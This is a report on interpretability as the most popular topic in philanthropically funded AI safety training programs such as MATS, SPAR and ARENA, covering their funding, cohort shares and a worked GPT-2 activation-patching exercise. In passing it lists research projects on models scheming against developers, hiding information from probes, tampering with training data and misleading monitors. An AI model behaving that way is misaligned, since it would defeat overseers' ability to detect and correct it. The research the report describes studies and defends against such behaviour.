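# Interpretability as the most popular way into philanthropically funded AI safety training

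## What interpretability research is and how safety training programs work

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. Short training programs, which philanthropists largely fund, bring new researchers into the field. For several years, more of their trainees worked on interpretability than on any other topic. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining the computation inside it.

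### Parameters, activations and what researchers do with them

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Text enters a language model as lists of numbers, and each layer of the network transforms the numbers that the layer before it produced. In the simplest kind of layer the transformation is

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W is a grid of numbers that fixes how strongly each input counts towards each output, b is a list of offsets, and f is a simple rule, such as replacing every negative value with zero. W and b are parameters. Developers adjust them during training and then normally leave them alone, so they are the same for every input. The numbers in h are activations. They exist only while the network processes a particular input, and a different input gives different activations.

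Anyone with a copy of the model can print out every parameter and activation, but the numbers come without labels. No programmer wrote the rules that the network follows, and a list of several thousand activations doesn't by itself show why the model produced a given output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent and how they lead to the output. This bears fairly directly on safety, because if a model gave false answers while its activations still encoded the true ones, a test of its answers alone could miss the difference.

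One of the simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect whether they contain a particular piece of information, such as whether the sentence the model just processed is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

Mechanistic interpretability is a narrower and more ambitious field that tries to identify the components inside a network that produce a behaviour, and the algorithm they carry out. A standard teaching example uses GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the model continues with "Anna". To find out which components are responsible, a researcher also runs the model on a version in which Anna gives the book, copies a single activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer moves from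 "Anna" towards "Tom". If it does, that activation matters to the behaviour. By repeating this technique, called activation patching, across the network, researchers can map the parts involved, which they call a circuit. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, offers a replication of the original paper on this task as sample course material.

The programs do not distinguish carefully between the broad and narrow senses of "interpretability". SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, the home page of a part-time research program, describes it as reverse-engineering neural networks and their internal representations, which is close to the mechanistic sense. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses the term more broadly at MATS, the largest mentored fellowship in the field. He has worked with about 60 trainees there, and his projects can include "simpler black box methods" such as reading and editing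 the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Someone in an interpretability group may therefore finish a project without examining the network's internals, so any count of interpretability trainees by group is rough.

### The agendas that compete for the same people

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, mainly through its behaviour. The evaluator writes tasks, runs the model on them and scores the results. One project SPAR offered in spring 2026 was a benchmark for how much AI agents can work out about their own situation.

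"Oversight and control" usually refers to two related lines of work. Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose output people cannot easily check. Control researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and try to limit the damage it could do. One control group at MATS studies defences against AI systems that tamper with training data, and whether a monitor can rely on a model's written reasoning.

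Theory research relies more on mathematics and philosophy than on experiments. A theory group at MATS studies when people could justifiably trust an AI system, and its mentor rates applicants roughly by multiplying their philosophical skill by their mathematical skill. Governance research covers laws, company policies and international agreements. SPAR's governance projects in spring 2026 included comparing the risk thresholds in AI companies' safety policies and planning how to monitor chip production if countries agreed to halt AI development.

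These fields overlap. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that takes MATS trainees with strong mathematics, uses theory to pursue an interpretability goal, which is to work out how to explain networks mechanistically. SPAR lists a project on whether models can hide information from probes under both AI control and mechanistic interpretability. It lists another, on early signs that a model is scheming against its developers, under those two categories and evaluations. SPAR's announced category totals for the round add up to about 166, although the program listed only 137 projects.

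### Bootcamps, fellowships and part-time projects

A bootcamp such as ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches a curriculum. ARENA's ninth round runs in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with around 30 places. The first week covers the basics of neural networks and is optional. Participants then spend a week on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and interpretability, a week on reinforcement learning, a week on evaluations, and a final week on their own project. On most of the early days, they work through programming exercises in pairs. ARENA selects people through an application form, a coding assessment and an interview, and looks for good Python skills and some knowledge of linear algebra, calculus and probability. It pays no stipend but covers travel, visa costs, accommodation and meals.

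Trainees in a full-time fellowship do research under a mentor, alongside any teaching. MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, divides its fellows into streams, each made up of one or more mentors and their trainees, who share a research agenda. For summer 2026, MATS planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Its first autumn cohort started on 28 September and ends on 4 December, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. Autumn fellows receive a living stipend of $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and housing, meals and travel.

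MATS sorts its streams into seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Interpretability falls mostly in the empirical track, which MATS describes as its largest and as the most common way into technical safety research. That track covers research based on experiments on real models, including control, oversight, evaluations and several other subjects, so its size is weak evidence of how popular interpretability itself is.

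SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time program whose trainees work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week on a mentor's project. The spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May, and SPAR advertised more than 130 projects for it, 18 of them in mechanistic interpretability. The previous round, in fall 2025, had 80 projects and 309 trainees in 55 countries, according to Kairos, the organization that runs SPAR. Kairos did not expect to hold another round until fall 2026.

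Each SPAR mentor chooses from the people who apply to their project, and applicants can apply to many projects at once. In fall 2025, SPAR placed 13% of those who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten, though the second group may also have been keener or better prepared. Trainees have traditionally been unpaid. According to a 2025 version of its website, SPAR funded neither mentors nor trainees, apart from computing costs on some projects, though this may have changed since.

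Headcounts are a poor guide to the relative size of these programs because weekly hours differ. At 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, 309 people work roughly 20,000 to 80,000 hours in total. The 120 full-time fellows that MATS planned for the summer would work about 58,000 hours over twelve weeks.

### From application to a first job

A software engineer who wants to do interpretability research but has never worked on AI safety might begin with a bootcamp such as ARENA, whose alumni include later MATS fellows. She could also apply directly to MATS, which accepts people with no experience in the field. Applications for the autumn 2026 cohort were due by 7 June, and MATS expected the first form to take an hour or two.

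She chooses one or more tracks on that form. If she advances, she applies to as many streams within them as she likes, which MATS compares to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, she may then face interviews, a coding assessment, a work test or a request for writing samples. MATS also contacts her references. She may not use a language model for any of this unless a form or test specifically allows it.

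How she gets her research question depends on the mentor. Some mentors assign a project, while others offer a list or talk through ideas until one looks promising. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, mentors pitch projects at the start. Fellows try some of them for about a week, state their preferences, and begin the main work in the second week. After that, our engineer can expect at least an hour a week with her mentor. She will probably also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who follows the project and helps when it gets stuck. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

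Ten weeks is short for a research project, and fellows who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The extension starts about two weeks after the main program, and fellows can spend it in Berkeley, in London or working remotely. MATS has accepted roughly 80% of applicants to the extension in recent cohorts, though the share of a whole cohort that stays on will be lower unless every fellow applies. Many fellows seem to write their papers during the extension. In the Anthropic stream, fellows frequently receive further funding and mentoring to complete their projects, usually as first or joint first authors.

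Fellows from the same stream often take long-term jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, reports that 80% of all the program's alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% have founded safety organizations or teams. He gave these figures in an appeal for donations, and they don't measure how many of these people would have entered the field without MATS.

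### Who pays

Fellowships of this kind are expensive. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For 120 fellows, that comes to about $3.2 million, not counting housing, offices or staff.

The main funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures also lists the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the same grant can appear under either organization's name.

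Open Philanthropy has supported MATS since the program's early cohorts. It recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort in 2022 and gave another $1,240,840 for the fourth in 2023. At that stage the money reached MATS through other nonprofits. Open Philanthropy gave one of them, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), $2,641,368 in November 2023 for its part in the program, and gave another, AI Safety Support, $732,631 for the winter 2023–24 cohort.

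By mid-2024 MATS was taking grants directly. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* grant page lists $3,382,029 in June 2024 for the program's sixth and seventh rounds. Good Ventures' *MATS Research* entry lists another $2,321,550 in March 2025 for project extensions for the winter 2024–25 cohort.

The sums then rose steeply. The 2025 donations in MATS's *Financial Transparency* statement include $11,823,980 in July and $3,629,280 in September from Coefficient Giving, and $1,520,150 and $3,038,300 in May from Good Ventures. Together these total about $20 million. Some of this money may be for grants awarded earlier, so adding these payments to the grants above could count some money twice.

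ARENA's grants are much smaller, but they have grown even faster. After an early grant of $18,800 from Open Philanthropy, the bootcamp received £245,895 (about $318,000) in July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* page for that year. The January 2025 grant was £845,790 (about $1,037,000), according to Good Ventures' entry of the same name, as revised in May 2025.

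Both programs' recent grants come from a "capacity building" budget, which pays for people and institutions more than for particular research results. However, since the grants of late 2023, the funder's standard description of MATS has listed interpretability as one of the program's fields, alongside alignment and governance.

Other donors contribute modestly. MATS lists $450,000 from BERI in March 2025, but BERI had earlier handled Open Philanthropy's money for the program, so this payment may not be independent of Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is also among the 2025 donors. In March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, which MATS valued at $120,000.

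## How large a share of training places goes to interpretability

In the winter of 2023–24, 44% of MATS trainees' research was on interpretability, more than twice the share of any other topic. But other ways of counting the same cohort give figures from 35% to 58%, and most figures for other cohorts and programs are lower.

### The winter of 2023–24

MATS chose 63 trainees that winter from 429 applicants, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who wrote the program's retrospective on the cohort. Interpretability's share of the cohort depends on which of the following one counts:

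| What is counted | Interpretability's share | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees' research | 44% | How did MATS divide its places? |
| Final presentations that featured interpretability | 52% | How many projects used it at all? |
| Final presentations on mechanistic interpretability | 37% | How much went to the narrower field? |
| Mentors working on mechanistic interpretability | about 8 of 23 (35%) | Who was there to supervise it? |
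| Trainees in Neel Nanda's group | 10 of 63 (16%) | How far did the total depend on one mentor? |
| Everyone taught, including Nanda's preliminary course | about 48 of 83 (58%) | How many people learned some interpretability? |

The best figure for interpretability's share of training places is 44%. That is more than the combined share of research on evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour (18%) and on oversight and control (17%). If each trainee counts once, about 28 people worked on interpretability and about 11 in each of the other two areas. Rocket and colleagues estimate that the whole field has roughly 500 technical researchers, so the interpretability trainees from this one cohort were equivalent to almost 6% of it.

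The 52% figure comes from the symposium at the end of the program, where trainees gave ten-minute talks over two days. Interpretability filled the whole first day. The figure is higher than 44%, probably because it includes every talk that featured interpretability, even if the main subject was something else. For example, a talk about a monitor for an untrustworthy model would feature interpretability if the monitor used a probe, but a tally of research topics might well put the work under control. Joint talks are unlikely to explain the difference. Nanda's trainees continued projects they had started in pairs, and if each pair gave a single talk, interpretability would have had fewer talks than people.

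Only 37% of the talks were on mechanistic interpretability. Another 15% examined or used a model's internals in some looser way. The 37% figure is therefore the better starting point for estimating how many trainees were looking for circuits. Quoting 52% as the share of "mech interp" overstates it by two fifths.

The estimate that about 8 mentors worked on mechanistic interpretability is one mentor's rough count. The total number of mentors is also unclear. The retrospective's introduction and MATS's *Winter 2024* page both give 20, but the retrospective goes on to name 7 returning mentors and 16 new ones, which makes 23. If the total was 20, the share working on mechanistic interpretability would be about 40%.

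More importantly, group sizes varied widely. Mentors averaged fewer than three trainees each, but Nanda had ten. Without his group, about 18 of the remaining 53 trainees (34%) and 7 of the remaining 22 mentors (32%) worked on interpretability. His group therefore accounts for most of the difference between interpretability's share of mentors and its share of trainees. The two percentages are this close partly by chance, because the trainee count uses the broad definition of interpretability and the mentor count uses the narrow one. Still, a list of mentors can be a misleading guide to what trainees work on.

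The highest figure in the table includes people who never reached the main program. Before the program began, Nanda taught a remote course of about a month to 30 people, who attended lectures on mechanistic interpretability, discussed its main papers and then did a two-week research project in pairs. He took ten of them into the ten-week program. The other mentors' trainees had no comparable course that winter, only strategy discussions during the program. If the 20 people who left after the course count as trainees, about 48 of 83 worked on interpretability. Another 14 people audited the course knowing they could not continue, and including them raises the share to 64%.

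These last figures are too high as a measure of research places, since a month of remote teaching is much less than ten weeks of supervised work in Berkeley. They are more relevant to how many people MATS introduced to the subject. For every trainee in Nanda's research group that winter, two others had taken his course and left with some interpretability training.

### Was that winter typical?

The previous cohort, in Summer 2023, had a different mix. About a third of its final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, according to a retrospective by Rocket, Gil and colleagues. MATS had 60 trainees and 15 mentors that summer, so it was almost as large as the winter program.

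The summer's fifth covers only mechanistic interpretability, so its closest winter equivalent is the 37% of talks rather than the 44%. On that comparison, mechanistic interpretability nearly doubled its share in half a year. Evaluations seem to have fallen from about a third to 18%, but part of this fall may come from a change in method, because the summer figure is for projects that "involved" evaluations and the winter one is for trainees' research.

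Evaluations were clearly ahead of mechanistic interpretability in Summer 2023, but possibly not ahead of interpretability as a whole. In the winter, interpretability as a whole had a share of talks 15 percentage points higher than mechanistic interpretability alone. A similar gap in the summer would have put all interpretability at about 35%, level with evaluations.

A small number of people can change the share this much. If each project stood for one trainee, a fifth of the summer cohort was 12 people and 37% of the winter cohort was 23, so one more large research group would account for most of the difference. The mentors had changed too, as only 7 of the winter program's 23 mentors had mentored for MATS before. I would not infer a steady trend from two consecutive cohorts that differ this much, and a lower share in a later cohort would not prove that interest in the subject was declining.

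The next summer, MATS expanded to about 90 trainees and 40 mentors, at least four of them in governance. By then it had decided to give interpretability a smaller share. MATS listed about 14 of 39 mentors under interpretability, but one of them judged that he and two others did not work on mechanistic interpretability. That left 11, or 28% of mentors, down from 35% in the winter by his count. Mentors' groups differed in size, so the share of mentors gives only a rough idea of how many trainees worked on the subject.

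### Summer 2026

More detailed numbers exist for Summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied to MATS and it made about 120 offers. They come from an unsigned analysis of the selection process by MATS (2026), dated 10 May. One part, *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, groups by research area 34 streams that recruited through the empirical track. Each row counts people who applied to at least one stream in that area, and the last column shows how many of them at least one stream placed on its ranked list of candidates.

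| Research area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Oversight and control | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 (9.4%) |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 71 | 4 (2.8%) |
| Other | 1 | 178 | 178 | 4 (2.2%) |

Interpretability had 8 of the 34 streams, or 24%. The rows add up to 35 because one stream, Shard, worked on both interpretability and control and appears under both. A few other assignments were judgment calls. For instance, one stream that worked on evaluations, control and monitoring went under evaluations because that came first on its list. Moving such streams would change the balance between evaluations and control, but not the number for interpretability.

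The table's omissions matter more. MATS left out three streams that had withdrawn, as well as Nanda's, because he selects his trainees through a separate process. Adding his stream brings interpretability to 9 of 35 streams, or 26%, but this could easily understate his effect on the number of trainees. A group of ten, like his in the winter of 2023–24, would make up 8% of a cohort of 120. The table also excludes groups that recruited only through other tracks, so it would miss a theory group that used mathematics to work towards interpretability.

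These numbers aren't enough to calculate an exact share of places. The streams' ranked lists included people MATS waitlisted as well as those it made offers to, and a person could appear on the lists of several areas. Governance and theory fellows also took some of the 120 places. I'd guess that between a fifth and a third of the cohort worked on interpretability, depending mainly on the size of Nanda's group.

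The analysis contains a contradiction, which is some reason to be careful with it. According to its written conclusions, control streams strongly prefer applicants with weaker mathematics, but its results table shows a slight preference for stronger mathematics. The counts of streams and applicants are much simpler than the statistical models behind that claim, and I see no similar contradiction in them.

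### Other programs

SPAR's figures count the projects that mentors offered. For spring 2026, SPAR tagged 19 of its 137 projects as mechanistic interpretability and 6 as developmental interpretability, which usually means studying how a network's internal structure forms during training. No project had both tags, so 25 projects, or 18%, had an interpretability tag.

By that count, interpretability was one large category among several. The alignment tag appeared on 32 projects, international governance on 22, AI security on 19 and AI control on 15. Evaluations had 20, but SPAR uses a separate tag for evaluating the behaviour of language models, and 30 projects had at least one of the two. Interpretability had fewer projects than evaluations whether or not the related tags are combined. Mechanistic interpretability alone had 19 projects to 20 for evaluations alone, and the combined tags had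 25 and 30.

Many of these projects belong to more than one field. Of the 19 mechanistic projects, only 7 had no other tag, and 5 were also tagged as AI control. For example, the project on detecting whether someone has poisoned a model's training data was tagged as both AI security and mechanistic interpretability. A trainee could join it because she cares about security and spend most of her time studying a model's internals.

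Some projects are also oddly tagged. Two of the six developmental projects are about getting a model to produce the same output each time it runs, which has little to do with explaining its behaviour. A project that rewards one model for provoking particular activations in another is tagged only as alignment, and one on interpreting models that reason in internal numbers instead of written text is tagged only as chain of thought. Removing the first two projects and adding the other two leaves the total at 25, so the tags may still be about right overall.

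These figures don't show what share of SPAR's trainees work on interpretability. The program averaged almost four trainees per project in fall 2025, but group sizes may vary by subject. If interpretability projects averaged twice as many trainees as other projects, the 18% of projects on interpretability would have about 31% of the trainees.

Interpretability seems to have been a smaller part of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship that brings researchers from fields such as biology, mathematics and the social sciences into AI safety. PIBBSS describes the work of 12 fellows from its summer 2024 program, and one of their projects was clearly on interpretability. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active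 at once. He found that the features did not occur independently of each other.

Three other PIBBSS projects could count as interpretability. Yevgeny Liokumovich worked on mathematics that researchers use in developmental interpretability, Baram Sosis tried to measure what language models believe while they reason, and Jan Bauer studied the geometry of how models learn from examples in a prompt. Interpretability's share of the 12 fellows was between 8% and 33%, depending on how many of these projects count. The remaining fellows' subjects ranged from machine consciousness to cooperation between language models, and one fellow was a journalist learning about AI safety for his future reporting.

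ERA, another fellowship, planned for two thirds of its 2024 fellows to work on governance or technical governance, which left at most a third for everything else, including interpretability. PIBBSS and ERA show that the mix of research areas at MATS was not inevitable, although their own mixes partly reflect the fact that they recruit different people than MATS does.

Dividing a bootcamp's places by topic makes less sense, because everyone takes the same course. At ARENA, a bootcamp that many people associate with interpretability, the topic takes up part of one week out of five, or up to two weeks for participants who choose it for their final project.

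### Places, applicants and mentors

Interpretability had more places at MATS than any other subject in the winter of 2023–24, and MATS expected it to remain the largest the following summer, at about 35% of research. It may already have led in Summer 2023, but the figures for that cohort don't establish this. It had probably lost its lead by Summer 2026, when interpretability streams ranked 41 people, compared with 60 for evaluations and 59 for oversight and control. If the rankings are a fair guide to places, Nanda would have needed almost 20 trainees to make up the difference. Interpretability wasn't the largest subject among SPAR's spring projects either, where alignment was well ahead.

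Interpretability also attracted more interest than any other research area among 1,331 people who had applied to MATS for summer 2024 or the following winter. This is better evidence of what newcomers wanted than the number of places, because MATS decides how many places each subject has.

In 2026, interpretability attracted the fewest applicants of the three main areas, with 604 against 627 for oversight and control and 699 for evaluations. But the differences are small, and the totals are little guide to what people wanted most. They add up to 1,930, while only about 600 applicants from the empirical track, plus some from other tracks, reached the stage where they chose streams. Most people therefore probably applied in at least two areas, and someone whose first choice was interpretability counts the same as someone who added one interpretability stream to improve her chances. The choice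 of tracks earlier in the process has the same problem, because applicants could select several, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and interpretability was not a track of its own.

Interpretability did attract the most applicants per stream of the three areas, with 76, over 50% more than oversight and control. I would not put much weight on this either. If the same 600 people applied to every stream at MATS, the area with the fewest streams would have the most applicants per stream, even though nobody preferred it. The figures also count each person only once per area, so they don't show how many applications a typical mentor had to read.

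Interpretability applicants were less likely to be ranked by at least one stream than applicants to oversight and control (6.8% compared with 9.4%), probably because of a shortage of interpretability streams. Those streams ranked about five people each, roughly as many as evaluations streams and slightly more than control streams, so their mentors don't seem to have been unusually reluctant to take people.

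Mentors' interest changed in a similar way. In 2024, interpretability was the most common research interest among 54 potential mentors who had applied to MATS, as it was among applicants. By 2026, evaluations and oversight and control each had more streams than interpretability. Adding Nanda's omitted stream doesn't change that order. If all three withdrawn streams were also on interpretability, its total would be 12, one more than evaluations but still fewer than the 13 in oversight and control.

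## Why interpretability is cheap to teach to beginners

A newcomer who can program can repeat part of a well-known interpretability result in an afternoon. The model and software are free, the computing costs almost nothing, and she can check her answer against a published paper. Few other first projects in AI safety have all of these advantages. Experienced researchers still have little time to teach, but Neel Nanda's course at MATS shows that one mentor can teach many people.

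### Patching GPT-2, start to finish

A common first experiment is to apply activation patching to sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Tom. Researchers call the task indirect object identification because the model has to name the person who receives something. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains much of how GPT-2 small does this. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for Nanda's free software library TransformerLens, takes beginners through a quick, rough version of the same analysis.

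GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. (The tutorial's figure of 80 million is close to the count without the tables that turn words into numbers.) It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Heads are therefore likely to be involved when a model has to pick out a name from earlier in the text.

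Our student starts with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The model gives a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It then converts the logits into probabilities. If z is a token's logit, its probability is

p = e^z / (the sum of e^z over all tokens)

To measure how well the model does the task, the student subtracts one logit from another:

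logit difference = z(Mary) − z(John)

Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio, so "Mary" is e^(logit difference) times as likely as "John". For one sentence in the tutorial, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and "John" has 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely, which matches the model's probabilities of 70.1% and 4.5%. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general boost to people's names, leaves the difference unchanged, so the student measures only what favors one name over the other.

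The tutorial uses four pairs of sentences, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in who does the giving. The average logit difference is 3.55, so in a typical sentence the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Eight sentences is a small sample, but Wang and colleagues got almost the same average, 3.56, from 100,000 sentences.

The experiment needs two ordinary runs of the model. In the clean run, John gives the bag, and the software saves every activation. In the corrupted run, Mary gives the bag. The student still treats "Mary" as the target, although it is now the wrong answer, so the average logit difference is −3.55. This is the clean figure with its sign reversed, because the tutorial uses the same eight sentences for both runs and swaps the members of each pair.

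Next comes the patch. The student runs the corrupted sentence again, but replaces the output of one attention head with that head's output from the clean run. The rest of the model then continues as usual. If the answer moves towards "Mary", the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. She puts the result on a simple scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

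Each term is a logit difference, so the denominator is 3.55 − (−3.55) = 7.10. If a patch raises the logit difference from −3.55 to −2.13, it scores 1.42 / 7.10 = 0.2, so it restored a fifth of the clean behaviour. A patch that does nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean answer scores 1. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards "John".

She repeats this for all 144 heads and plots the scores on a grid. Only a few heads matter much. The table shows the main ones, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from 0.

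| Heads | Where their output matters | What they seem to do |
|---|---|---|
| L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | The second "John" | Detect that this name has appeared before |
| L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | The final "to" | Bring that information to the end of the sentence |
| L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | The final "to" | Look back at "Mary" and raise or lower her logit |

The grid doesn't show what the heads do, so the student patches two parts of each head separately: which words it attends to, and what information it takes from them. The first matters most for the early and late heads, and the second for the middle ones. These results suggest that the model detects the repeated name, passes this information to the end of the sentence, and copies the name that was not repeated. Wang and colleagues reached the same broad explanation with much more careful methods.

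Two of the late heads, L10H7 and L11H10, push against the right answer. A beginner who found this on her own might suspect a bug in her code. But Wang and colleagues found these heads too, and speculated that they stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong. A beginner who can check her result against the paper can be fairly sure the effect is real.

### What the exercise costs

One patch takes three forward passes (runs of the model), one for each of two prompts and a third for the patched version. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for people without expertise, presents patching this way. A student who tests all 144 heads can reuse the first two passes, so she needs only one more pass per head.

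A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The tutorial's sentences are 15 tokens long, including a start marker, so one pass through a sentence takes about 3.7 billion operations. Running each of the eight sentences once for each of the 144 heads takes 4.3 trillion. A graphics processor (GPU) that does 10 trillion operations a second, which is slow by current standards, would finish the arithmetic in less than half a second. The student will probably wait longer because the software has to start each pass separately.

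All the patching in the tutorial, including its tests of whole layers and separate word positions, takes 972 passes, or about three seconds of arithmetic. At $1 an hour for a GPU, that costs less than a tenth of a cent. It is so cheap mainly because OpenAI has already paid to train the model, and the student only runs it on short sentences.

The short wait matters more to a beginner's learning than the low price. A student who gets results in seconds can try ten ideas in an hour and discover most of her mistakes before she forgets what she did. Nanda designed TransformerLens to keep the time between an idea and its result as short as possible, so that research would "feel like play".

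How soon a beginner can start practical research depends on what she already knows. *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 lines*, another tutorial, claims that one weekend is enough, but it is for readers who already understand how a transformer works. A software engineer with no background in machine learning should expect to spend a few weeks learning that first, which is about what a bootcamp provides.

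### Other first projects

Suppose the student instead used reinforcement learning to train a language model with a billion parameters, rewarding it for the answers she wants. If she made 1,000 updates, each based on 64 answers of 500 tokens, the model would generate 32 million tokens. Generating and learning from each token takes about eight operations per parameter, so the training would take 60,000 times as much arithmetic as testing all 144 heads. The GPU that finished the patching in half a second would need at least seven hours. Results in reinforcement learning also vary from run to run, so she ought to repeat the experiment several times before trusting the result.

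A beginner could choose a toy problem, such as balancing a pole on a simulated cart, and train a small network in minutes. That would teach the method but very little about language models. GPT-2 small is a poor language model, but it learned from ordinary text, and nobody designed it as a teaching example.

A student can evaluate frontier models, the most capable ones available, without a GPU, because she pays the developer to run them. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 200 short questions might cost a dollar. A test of AI agents with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt would cost about $400, and she would pay again whenever she corrected the tasks. Knowing whether the test is any good is harder than paying for it. A model might fail because it lacks the ability or because she wrote unclear instructions, and she has no published answer to check against.

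Frontier models also change every few months, so a tutorial on evaluating one of them soon goes out of date. GPT-2 small has not changed since 2019, so a student who runs the patching tutorial today should get the same numbers as earlier students. Researchers still find the task convenient for some of the same reasons that teachers do. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it because the answer is a single token, the sentences are easy to vary, and there is earlier work to compare against.

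Theory requires no computing, but it probably takes more of mentors' time than any other subject, because beginners get very little feedback without a mentor. A student who runs an experiment on GPT-2 can find out within seconds that her hypothesis is wrong, but if she writes a mistaken definition of when people can trust an AI system, she may not notice the mistake until someone more experienced reads it.

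### Tutorials, software and ready-made problems

Interpretability was less convenient to learn in 2021. In an exercise set published that year on Transformer Circuits, a site where Anthropic's researchers publish interpretability work, readers had to write the parameters of attention heads by hand so that the heads would carry out a given algorithm. This is a good way to understand a head in detail, but readers learn nothing about a trained model from it.

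TransformerLens made it much easier to move on to a trained model. A beginner can save or replace one head's output with a few lines of code, instead of having to find and edit the right place in the model's own code. The library includes more than 40 open models, and she can switch between them by changing the model's name. Wang and colleagues also published the code for their experiments, so she can check how they ran them.

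Trainees have helped maintain these tools. Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored at MATS, used to maintain TransformerLens and wrote SAE Lens, a library for sparse autoencoders, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features that sparse autoencoders find, lets people look inside a model without writing code. MATS trainees organized an event around it in the winter of 2023–24.

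Beginners also need to understand the papers and find something to work on. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field's vocabulary and describes several well-understood circuits, including the one for indirect objects. Nanda also gives people who apply to work with him a long list of suggested research problems. Choosing a problem is one of the hardest parts of research for beginners because they can't easily tell which questions are both interesting and small enough. A good list keeps them from spending weeks on a hopeless project, and their mentors don't have to talk them out of it.

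ARENA turned research papers into a course. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes starting with something concrete, replicating and understanding it, and then rewriting the replication as exercises. The exercises on indirect objects are meant to show students what exploratory research on a transformer looks like. This method works best when a paper's experiments are small enough for one person to repeat, as experiments on GPT-2 small often are. The exercise writer does this work once, and every later class can use the result.

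The classes are small. ARENA's fifth round had 28 participants, its sixth had 27 in September 2025, and the next two had 29 in January 2026 and 26 in May, for a total of 110. According to ARENA, some participants in the sixth round wanted two weeks on interpretability instead of one, although one of them wondered whether this was just because they had enjoyed it so much.

The material reaches more people than these numbers include, because other groups also use it. One programmer worked through it in a study group and, in the online notes *ARENA*, traces the course to MLAB, an earlier bootcamp that Redwood Research ran. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time version for people who can't leave a job or family to study abroad.

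The instructors don't all need to be experts. One former ARENA participant had done only two of the five sets of interpretability exercises but later worked as a teaching assistant for all five. After skimming the start of an unfamiliar set, they could usually help students who were stuck. That would be much harder in a subject where each student was working on a different problem without written solutions.

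### How Nanda trains 30 people at once

Cheap experiments let one mentor, Nanda, choose the 30 participants in his preliminary course for MATS in the winter of 2023–24 by having applicants try research. They spent about ten hours, and at most 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, then showed him what they had found.

The test is practical because applicants can do real research at home in ten hours. In a similar test in reinforcement learning, applicants would spend much of that time waiting for models to train, and those with better computers would have an advantage. Nanda can also judge applicants on work close to the job, which helps him find talented people who have no relevant degree or publications. Five of the eight people in his research group in summer 2025 had started with very little experience of mechanistic interpretability.

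Course participants also watched Nanda do research live and discussed papers, including the one on the indirect-object circuit. A lecture takes an hour of his time whether 10 people attend or 40. He chose the ten people he kept mainly by the two-week projects done at the end. Because participants worked in pairs, he had 15 projects to judge instead of 30.

Neel Nanda has changed the format very little since. The test for a round he advertised in August 2025 took about 12 hours, with a limit of 20. About 32 people were to join the five-week course, and around eight of them would continue to a 12-week research phase in Berkeley. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) again offered about 32 places, with the course running from 2 February to 6 March 2026.

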